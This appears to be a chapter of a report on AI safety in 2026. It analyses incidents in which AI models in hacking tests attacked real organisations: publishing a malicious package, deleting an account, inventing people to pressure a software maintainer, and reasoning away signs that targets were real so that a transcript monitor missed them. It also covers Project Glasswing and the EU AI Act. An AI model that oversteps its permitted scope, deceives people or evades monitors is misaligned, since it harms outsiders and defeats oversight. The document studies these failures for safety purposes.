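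*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that if well-behaved agents do not guarantee a well-behaved group, well-behaved groups will not guarantee good institutions either. That is logically sound, but it leaves out how easily researchers repaired several of the failures. Naming a safety lead took about one sentence in a manager's instructions. There is also no human baseline. Human teams overlook things too, and anyone deciding whether to replace them with agents needs to know which kind of team overlooks more.

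Greater general ability has not closed the gap by itself, as the results for Mythos Preview show, but training can still change how agents treat one another. In the computing laboratory, Opus 5 never stopped or cut back another user's job without consent, while the GPT and Qwen models did so about four to seven times per run. Paliskara and colleagues propose training agents to consider the welfare of other agents and their users. None of these studies tested such training, which would have to avoid producing agents that meddle. Training also cannot help an agent act on a message it has not yet received.

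These results are strong evidence against judging safety from tests of the model alone. They are weaker evidence against the narrow view as a whole, which also covers the AI system. A team of nine coders under one employer, with its instructions and division of labour, is an AI system, and the company that runs it can test the team before using it. When agents serve different people, each agent is part of the others' environment and no single user can reorganise the group, but the operator of the booking site can do so by refusing an order until the agent placing it has read its messages.

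## The 2026 cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

The agents in those experiments worked in simulated clinics, laboratories and markets, so their failures hurt nobody. In the summer of 2026, several AI developers discovered that agents they had meant to confine to simulations had broken into the computers of real organisations. Anthropic at first attributed its cases mainly to a faulty test set-up. Six weeks later, after experimenting on the models involved, it concluded that they were also at fault.

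The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, which measure how well a model can hack. The model is given a fictional scenario and must break into a machine on a practice network to retrieve hidden information, the "flag". Developers use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. During the tests they switch off the filters that normally block hacking, because otherwise they would be measuring the filters rather than the model. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that switching off the filters is safe only if the test is properly contained.

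An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments, and a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic left the environments connected to the internet. In its prompts, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but did not tell it which systems it was allowed to attack.

### The search and the four incidents

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic began checking its own records two days later. It reviewed 141,006 test runs, found three incidents and reported them on 30 July. The two affected organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the incidents.

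In August Anthropic discovered that its search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including records of training and of tests unrelated to hacking. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to examine. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target | How the run ended |
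|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library, then entered a security company's database | Simulated | Time ran out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for the fictional one, copied user data and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise | It lost access |
| Internal research model | Lost its assigned target and broke into another organisation's system | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | It stopped by itself |
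| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system and read one person's data | Part of the exercise | It used up its budget |

Four separate runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, so the total was seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. The first three incidents came from six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate is a poor guide to how a model behaves when it finds an open connection, because many of the runs may not have had one.

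Meta and Google had incidents too. CNN reported Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

### The July diagnosis

On 30 July Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. Anthropic had decent reasons for this view. It had told the models they were offline, practice networks often contain realistic details, and breaking into another machine was the task. No model had pursued a goal of its own. The research model, the newest of the three, had also stopped once it recognised a real company, and Anthropic took this as a tentative sign that more advanced models behave better.

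But the diagnosis relied on the models' reasoning, the text a model produces as it works through a problem. Claude wrote that the internet was simulated, so Anthropic reported that Claude believed it. In September the company admitted that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. It explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and it had published six days after finding them.

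The proposal *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* recommends preserving the evidence before a preferred explanation becomes the official account. Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so it could test its explanation against them. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed two alignment problems alongside the security failure.

The right remedy depends on why the model acted as it did. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a simple block on destructive actions should be enough for a model that is merely confused, but a model that intends to subvert its overseers will find a way around the block. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had tried to evade oversight in these incidents, but honest confusion was also a poor description of what happened.

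### Replaying the attacks

The September assessment relied partly on resampling. Researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, changed some of the text in the model's context, and had the model continue from there many times. If the change altered what the model did next, the text they had changed had influenced the original decision.

They first showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its run, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised signs of the real internet after only 1 per cent of its actions. Unlike the copies, it had been told that there was no internet access, so part of this gap may reflect reasonable trust in the prompt.

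In the replays, the researchers added signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still went ahead in about 45 per cent, as before. This makes its behaviour harder to excuse, because if a belief that it was in a simulation had been driving the attack, weakening that belief should have made it go ahead less often.

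Mythos 5 did give up that route in every replay when one line of output explicitly stated that the machine was on the public internet, though in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated alternative. Reminders about which systems were in scope quickly became less effective. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40 per cent if the reminder came three turns earlier.

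Opus 4.7 had a different fault. It identified the company as real but acted as if the organisers had arranged its participation, and it hardly ever checked whether it had permission. In replays, it acted against the company's site 69 per cent of the time, counting runs in which it only read pages. A record showing that the business had existed for years barely changed this rate. A notice on the site forbidding access cut it to 23 per cent, and a note from the operator cut it to zero.

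The research model's decision to stop, the most hopeful fact in the July report, looked much less impressive after the replays. From the same point in the transcript, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. (It might still have stopped later, if each further action gave it a fresh chance.)

Anthropic concluded that the models showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. Tools for inspecting a model's internal activity gave weak hints that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down, but the company considers those results inconclusive.

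### A test with the connection open on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a case from the British institute's testing in July. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so a false assurance that they were offline cannot explain what they did. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. A human reviewer saw through the attempt, so the code was never accepted.

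AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. This is some evidence that the choice of model mattered, though the runs were not a controlled comparison. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. In others, the agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed.

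In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this attack for AISI with simulated responses. They edited the summary that Mythos 5 kept of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With all 16 added, the model still attacked in every replay, although when asked directly it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

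### Newer models in simulated tests

Anthropic and AISI each built simulated hacking exercises to see how often models would attack outsiders. Anthropic's exercises had no solution within the permitted scope, and Anthropic counted any severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. AISI counted attempts to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. The table gives the percentage of runs in which models took any of the counted actions.

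| Model | Anthropic's test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39 | 8 |
| Mythos 5 | 82 | 60 |
| Opus 5 | 31 | 1 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0.3 |

Mythos 5 was the worst model in both tests, and its successors did much better. The absolute rates are less reliable than this comparison, because in Anthropic's test another AI played the outside world and actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had also correctly stated that something around it was fake. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence, because Mythos 5 also said that a real person was fake.

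The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of AISI's runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. A model that behaves well because it suspects an alignment test may behave worse when it doesn't suspect one. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the improvement was real or came from this suspicion. They also found that Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 usually held back because of practical obstacles, not because they judged an attack to be wrong, so these models might attack more often where it is easier.

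### But for the open connection, but for the model

Lawyers often ask whether harm would have happened "but for" a particular act or omission. By that standard, both the test environment and the model contributed to Anthropic's incidents.

If Irregular's machines had been offline, no outsider would have suffered in any of the four cases. Anthropic accepts this. The assessment claim, that whoever judges a system should also examine its surroundings, is easy to defend here because checking the connections before the tests began would have taken little effort.

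Stopping when the evidence pointed to real targets would also have prevented the worst of the harm. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and not acceptable, but it then reasoned away the concern. It published the package more than 1,300 actions later, so it had time to stop. The research model had already broken into a real company by the time it recognised that the company was real, so it would have had to interpret the evidence correctly much sooner. Opus 4.7 had already recognised that its target was real, so it needed to ask who had given permission.

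Such restraint is possible, but no model in Anthropic's replays showed it reliably. Opus 5 declined to continue every time it was placed at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, but it almost never declined when placed at the point where the research model had begun to attack its neighbours.

Some remedies were also simpler than building a better model. Researchers replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay, it gave up within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the session going. A working exit might have prevented that incident without changing the model or closing the open connection.

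People and defences outside the tests limited the damage. The software library's security system removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, and a cautious reviewer stopped the attack in the AISI case. AISI acknowledges that the margin was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance.

### How either diagnosis can become an excuse

The but-for test does not rank causes, so anyone who wants to clear the model can truthfully blame the environment. The July report described the open connection accurately, but a reader could have concluded that closing it would solve the problem. Closing it would not have changed Mythos 5's habits, which would still matter where the connection has to stay open, and many useful agents need the internet to do their work. Mythos 5 was also reckless outside hacking exercises. In simulated coding tasks that could not be finished within the permitted boundaries,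 it tried to get past them in 59 per cent of runs, and Mythos 5.1 never did. Anthropic thinks the worst behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and found that the hacking filters on its generally available models would have blocked the three incidents it examined in depth.

Blaming the model can excuse a faulty environment just as easily. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Nobody had verified that configuration or was watching the runs live. A company that called the incidents a pure alignment failure could leave these faults unfixed and wait for a better model. AISI (2026) argues instead that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. The OpenAI incident shows how hard this is, because the models found a way out of a sealed environment.

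The two layers also interact. Anthropic tested whether a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 per cent. So the fault in the model would have disabled one of the safeguards meant to catch it, and anyone who assessed the model and the monitor separately would have overestimated the protection.

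Anthropic says one of its own training decisions probably contributed to Mythos 5's misbehaviour. It had trained two versions of the model, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible and one without them. The exercises were new, and there was weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and its slightly worse alignment scores were within the normal variation, so Anthropic chose that one. It now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake. No court or regulator can hold a model to account, so a finding against Mythos 5 is in practice a finding about how Anthropic trained and tested it.

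### Repairs and outside review

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to run the tests without internet access by default, and to check this before each one. It also asks them to confirm that the task can be solved, monitor the run live and state its limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not as claims about the environment that may turn out to be false. Anthropic can demand this because the testers need its models. AISI made similar changes to its own tests and resumed most of them around the start of October, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports.

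The revised diagnosis is more believable than the first because it was unfavourable to Anthropic's product, but Anthropic still chose the methods and wrote the conclusions. In September, Anthropic agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR would get wide access to transcripts and staff for eight weeks, with an option to extend. It had already looked into the OpenAI case. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents using an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack over several days.

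As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published findings on Anthropic's four incidents. The October paper *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is not a substitute, because it was a lighter review based only on Anthropic's own report. For now, the best outside support for the September diagnosis is AISI's work on Mythos 5. That work concerns a different incident, in a test that AISI had left open to the internet.

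## Project Glasswing: repairing software before a model is released

When Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during tests, other people's defences limited the damage. In April 2026, before those incidents became known, Anthropic started Project Glasswing to strengthen such defences across the software industry. It had trained Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software before other developers' models made the same skill common.

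Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside partners at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access to Mythos Preview. By then the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The model had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times.

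Repairing flaws has an advantage over training a model to refuse dangerous requests, because no one can exploit a repaired flaw, whereas a model deciding whether to refuse has to guess what the user intends, as in the phishing case. But the plan works only if defenders repair the important flaws before similar models spread. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) that many other developers would have such models within 6 to 12 months.

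### From 6,202 suspected flaws to 75 patches

The most detailed figures are for open-source software, which is often maintained by volunteers and whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 such projects by 22 May. Its first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives these numbers for flaws rated high or critical, the top two grades of severity.

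| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| Security experts assessed it | 1,752 |
| They found it to be real | 1,587 |
| They confirmed it as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reported it to the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers patched it | 75 |

Most of the first drop occurs because nobody had yet assessed the other 4,450. Of those that experts had assessed, 91 per cent were real flaws and 62 per cent deserved a high or critical rating. If those proportions held for the rest, the 6,202 would include nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The later groups are not all subsets of the earlier ones. The 530 include flaws whose severity only the model had judged, because some maintainers had asked for reports without waiting for an assessment. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

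One repaired flaw was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used it to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity and set up a fake bank site that looked genuine to visitors.

The partners had meanwhile found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Anthropic did not say how many they had repaired in total. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

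### Why repair was the bottleneck

Mythos Preview needed almost no human help to find flaws, but people had to reproduce each one, judge its severity, check whether a fix already existed and write to the maintainer, who then had to design and release a patch. Maintainers were already struggling with large numbers of poor bug reports written by AI. Several told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly to give them time to design patches.

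The request makes sense because whoever finds a flaw normally publishes it after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. A volunteer who receives twenty serious reports at once and can fix only five before the deadline risks having the other fifteen published. But slower reporting is safe only while nobody else finds the same flaws, so it becomes more dangerous as flaw-finding models spread.

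Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. First, most of the 90-day period still lay ahead. Second, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had to search for those patches itself and probably missed some. Third, Anthropic conceded that its reports were adding work to an already overloaded system.

Repairs went faster when companies owned the code. In three weeks, business customers of a new Anthropic product patched over 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on sale. Anthropic attributed the speed to customers fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. The safety benefit of a flaw-finding model therefore depends partly on who maintains the code, which evaluators cannot learn by testing the model.

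The programme's budget did not match this bottleneck. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Many partners used the free access to write patches as well as find flaws, but volunteers elsewhere still had to deal with the reports. In June Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting and fixing them and getting the patched software to users.

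### Disputed figures

The security expert Bruce Schneier thought there was "something fishy" about the data. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic was asking for trust while refusing to release details.

Anthropic had a good reason to withhold some details, since publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. It had also set up a public ledger with a digital fingerprint of each flaw it had reported or planned to report. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can check them against the fingerprint, so it cannot rewrite a finding. This check doesn't show that a flaw is serious, or that another model would have missed it.

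The next table covers flaws of every severity in open-source software. The May figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from the dashboard itself, which Anthropic (2026) updates.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
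| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch rose from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number without one tripled. After more than five months, the 90-day period no longer explained the whole gap, though it still applied to the newest reports.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, is harsher. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 217 repairs with the 37,966 findings and calls the numbers damning. The comparison is unfair because the larger figure includes everything the model flagged, before anyone checked it, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains. The 217 also comes from the ledger, while the dashboard gives 629. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had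 found the same mismatch in September, when the ledger showed 202 repairs and the dashboard 421. Over the next two months, the count rose by 15 in the ledger and by 208 on the dashboard. Anthropic's notes do not explain the difference, so it is hard to say whether repair has stalled.

Garrity also took a jump in duplicates, from 2 to about 1,670, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic delayed. But Anthropic's notes define a duplicate as a repeat of another of its own findings, so the jump is weak evidence of delay, though it does mean that Anthropic had sent some maintainers the same flaw twice. Maintainers had patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic told them, which is better evidence of delay.

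Garrity's criticism of the reports' quality is more convincing. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5 per cent in the top two grades and the maintainers put 51.3 per cent there. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, had analysed 34 reports by early November. Of these, 19 were not security flaws and six were of low severity. Anthropic says that 94 per cent of the findings its outside firms reviewed were real, but that figure includes flaws that somebody had already reported or that the maintainer is unlikely to fix.

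Because suspected flaws need human checking, Anthropic started a service for projects willing to do the checking themselves. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 suspected flaws by October. Maintainers who join get the model's reports immediately, with no human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, so it offers little to the maintainers who had asked for fewer reports.

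Another approach is to reduce a program's attack surface, the parts an attacker can reach, instead of repairing flaws one by one. In October, Claude flagged 493 issues in 25 open-source projects as part of such an effort. Removing a little-used feature also removes any undiscovered flaws in it. Constantin (2026), in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*, quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake, who calls this "the one thing that reliably works".

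None of these counts measures how many attacks the project prevented. Garrity traced 442 publicly listed flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. He takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but timely patches could also explain the low number.

### The adaptation framework

Two years before Glasswing, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divided the path from an AI capability to its harmful effects into five steps and described a type of intervention for each. The first two types change which capabilities exist and who has them. The other three, which the paper calls avoidance, defence and remedy, are adaptation. They change the rest of society so that a capability does less harm once it spreads. The table applies the five steps to an attack on a power grid, using the paper's suggestions for protecting critical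 infrastructure.

| Step | Example | Possible intervention | Glasswing's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can find software flaws | Train it without that skill | None |
| Diffusion | Other people get the model | Release it in stages | Access for chosen organisations only |
| Use | Terrorists use it to attack a power grid | Avoid: detect and prosecute attackers | Little |
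| Initial harm | The grid goes down | Defend: find and patch flaws | Its main purpose |
| Impact | Hospitals lose electricity | Remedy: backup power, repair plans, compensation | None |

Glasswing combined a restriction on the model with a change to its environment. The restriction was meant to gain time for repairs that would outlast it. The project could do little for a hospital whose electricity had already failed. Restricting who gets a model also cannot prevent harm while its developer is still testing it, as that summer's incidents showed.

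Bernardi and colleagues expect measures aimed at the model to become less effective over time, because training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper. By one estimate, the computing to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million, and two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A government would therefore eventually have to supervise very small developers, which they consider impractical and undesirable. Safeguards can also fail, and restricting what a model can do hampers people who use it for good purposes. They compare this to climate policy, where cutting emissions addresses the cause and adaptation reduces the harm from the warming that happens anyway.

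Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as society's capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out, and measuring the results. Glasswing did well at identifying risks, but carrying out the responses was much harder. Bernardi and colleagues had warned that adaptation could fail for lack of institutional capacity, and overworked volunteers are a clear example.

*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language essay on the framework, points to road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. It credits speed limits, changing attitudes to drink-driving, crumple zones and airbags. Crumple zones and airbags are changes to the car, so the example supports improving the machine as well as its environment.

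### Resilience or nonproliferation

In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that governments should put resilience ahead of restrictions on models. They had made a similar case in their 2024 essay, where they argued that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. They use "nonproliferation", a term from nuclear arms control, for a policy of keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands.

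Nuclear nonproliferation worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, since the main techniques are well known and rivals can catch up within months. To make AI nonproliferation last, a government would have to restrict open models and even paid access to closed ones, and it would probably claim similar powers over the next technology. Kapoor and Narayanan also object that the burden falls on companies that make tools rather than on the people who misuse them. They cite the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and officials eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

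Their model for resilience is the response to internet worms, programs that copied themselves from machine to machine and did billions of dollars of damage. Companies improved their browsers and operating systems, got better at patching, and paid people who reported flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Automated tools that find flaws faster than any person have been free to everyone for years, and defenders came to rely on them.

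That precedent is only partly reassuring. The FFmpeg flaw had survived five million passes by automated testing tools, so the new models find flaws that the old tools miss. Attackers also need less time than defenders, because they can use a flaw as soon as they have a working exploit, while defenders must write a patch, release it and get people to install it. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the earlier transition was painful and that AI may again give attackers the advantage for a while.

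The obvious objection is that resilience takes time to build, and restricting access to a model can provide that time. Bernardi and colleagues recommended staged release for this reason. The essay accepts much of this argument. It says that restricting access may help in the short run and that evaluating models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and it calls Glasswing important but insufficient. The remaining disagreement is about how long restrictions should last and who should impose them. A company can hold back its own model for a few months without any new government powers, whereas a ban on open models would require many.

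The essay's strongest concession is that resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan think the US federal government is bad at all of these. A restriction on AI companies may need only a decision by the executive, which makes it tempting even if it works less well. So a government may be least able to carry out the policy they consider best. They still prefer to improve ordinary policymaking, because a defence that relies on restriction alone could fail if someone found a much cheaper way to train models.

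### A head start of about half a year

The time gained by restricting a model depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that open models had already made the debate about restricting Mythos irrelevant. Measurements since then show a short but useful gap. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The two organisations used different tests, so the later figure does not mean that the gap has widened.

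Six months is usually enough time for a single flaw. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, though this average presumably excludes flaws not yet patched. Users then have to install the patch. Flaws already under attack typically take three months to patch, according to an Infosecurity Magazine headline about findings by the rating agency Moody's. Even the full 90 days before publication, plus 45 more for users to update, would fit into six months.

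Clearing the whole queue would take far longer. Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of known patches rose by 532, or about 100 a month. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to deal with the 4,458 reports that had no known patch in November, before starting on the flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported. This estimate is crude because some of the reports are false alarms, some patches go uncounted and maintainers presumably start with the worst flaws. Still, to clear those reports within the 6 to 7 months measured by Epoch AI, they would have to work about seven times faster.

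The head start is also largely over. In AISI's tests, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Mythos 5, a successor to the model Anthropic withheld in April.

A patch can help attackers, because it shows where the flaw was. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 per release. The victim had to click only once. Developers of open-source software often publish a fix in the code before the update reaches users, so finding and fixing more flaws gives attackers more of these opportunities unless updates also arrive faster.

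A half-year delay was probably worthwhile for a product like Firefox, whose developers could fix hundreds of flaws in one version. It may have done much less for the schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies that Kapoor and Narayanan consider poorly defended, since many of them lack the staff to use such a model or install patches quickly.

### Who chose the first defenders

Anthropic decided who could use Mythos Preview first. In June, after working with existing partners, the security industry, software maintainers and the US government, it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

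This is a sensible way to prevent large losses, because one repair in widely shared code protects everyone who uses it. But it favours big suppliers, and each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. A small hospital with weak security could need the help badly and still fail to qualify. Anthropic later reached some organisations like this indirectly. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* that in October the company enlisted 11 firms in a programme to protect operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

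Besides advising, the US government at one point issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By October, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 to security professionals who qualified for one of three tiers of access, and it had moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. When it launched the project in April, Anthropic had suggested that an independent body with members from companies and the public sector might be the best home for such work in the medium term, but in October security teams were still applying to Anthropic for access.

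## How far the EU AI Act reaches beyond the system

Anthropic could give chosen organisations a model that found software flaws, but it could not make anyone install a patch. A legislature can impose duties on every organisation that uses an AI system, and the European Union has partly done this in its AI Act, which became law in August 2024. Most of the Act's duties fall on developers, but several articles also bind employers, public offices and others that use AI systems.

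### A law modelled on product safety

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) follows the EU's standard scheme for regulating products, which also covers toys and lifts. The maker states what the product is for, checks it against legal requirements before sale and attaches a CE mark. The maker may then sell the product in every member state, and national governments may not add restrictions unless the Act authorises them.

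This procedure applies only to "high-risk" AI systems. Some of these are safety components of products that already need an outside check, such as medical devices. Others have sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Examples include analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Because Annex III lists uses, classification already depends on more than the model. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but one that uses the same model to rank restaurants is not.

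The Act's scheme assumes that one company answers for the product, that it can foresee how customers will use it, and that a check made before sale will still hold afterwards. This is reasonable for a lift, which works much the same wherever it is installed, but the effects of a hiring tool depend on who applies, how many CVs the recruiter has to read and what the employer does with the ranking. The Act makes some allowance for this. A system's "intended purpose" includes the context and conditions of use, though the developer specifies that purpose. Developers must also consider misuse that could foreseeably result from human behaviour or from interaction with other AI systems.

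### Seven provisions that go further

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The last column of the table reflects those changes and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Provision | Who must act | What it omits | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
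| Staff literacy (Article 4) | Developers and deployers | Any required level of knowledge | In force, but weakened |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Developers design for it, deployers staff it | The reviewer's workload | Delayed to December 2027 |
| Other deployer duties (Article 26) | Deployers | The deployer's aims | Delayed to December 2027 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies and some private ones | Most private employers | Delayed to December 2027 |
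| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Developers | Slow effects on society | In force on paper |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | Deployers | A right to overturn the decision | In force on paper |
| Systemic-risk duties (Article 55) | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Deployers | In force |

The original Article 4 required companies to aim for a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Under the new text, they must "take measures to support" AI literacy but don't have to guarantee any specific level. The EU justified the change by saying that the stricter duty was a burden on small firms. *AI Omnibus*, by the civil liberties campaign group ECNL, objects that companies are no longer accountable for the result.

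The European Commission's text of *Article 26* contains the widest set of duties, which apply to deployers of high-risk systems. Deployers must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system on them, and deployers must inform anyone the system helps make decisions about. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database.

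**Oversight.** Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, a problem the NTSB found in the Tempe crash. Deployers must choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority", but they can organise their own resources, and the Act doesn't limit the overseers' workload. Even a well-trained recruiter who has to review 400 applications in four hours has only 36 seconds for each.

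**Impact assessment.** Before first using a high-risk system, some deployers must describe how it fits into their work, whom it could harm, who will oversee it, and how people can complain. The European Commission's text of *Article 27* limits this duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and those using AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. These deployers must send the results to the market surveillance authority but need not wait for its approval. Since July, they may complete parts of the assessment by referring to one they have already done under data protection law. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, warns that this could narrow the assessment to data protection.

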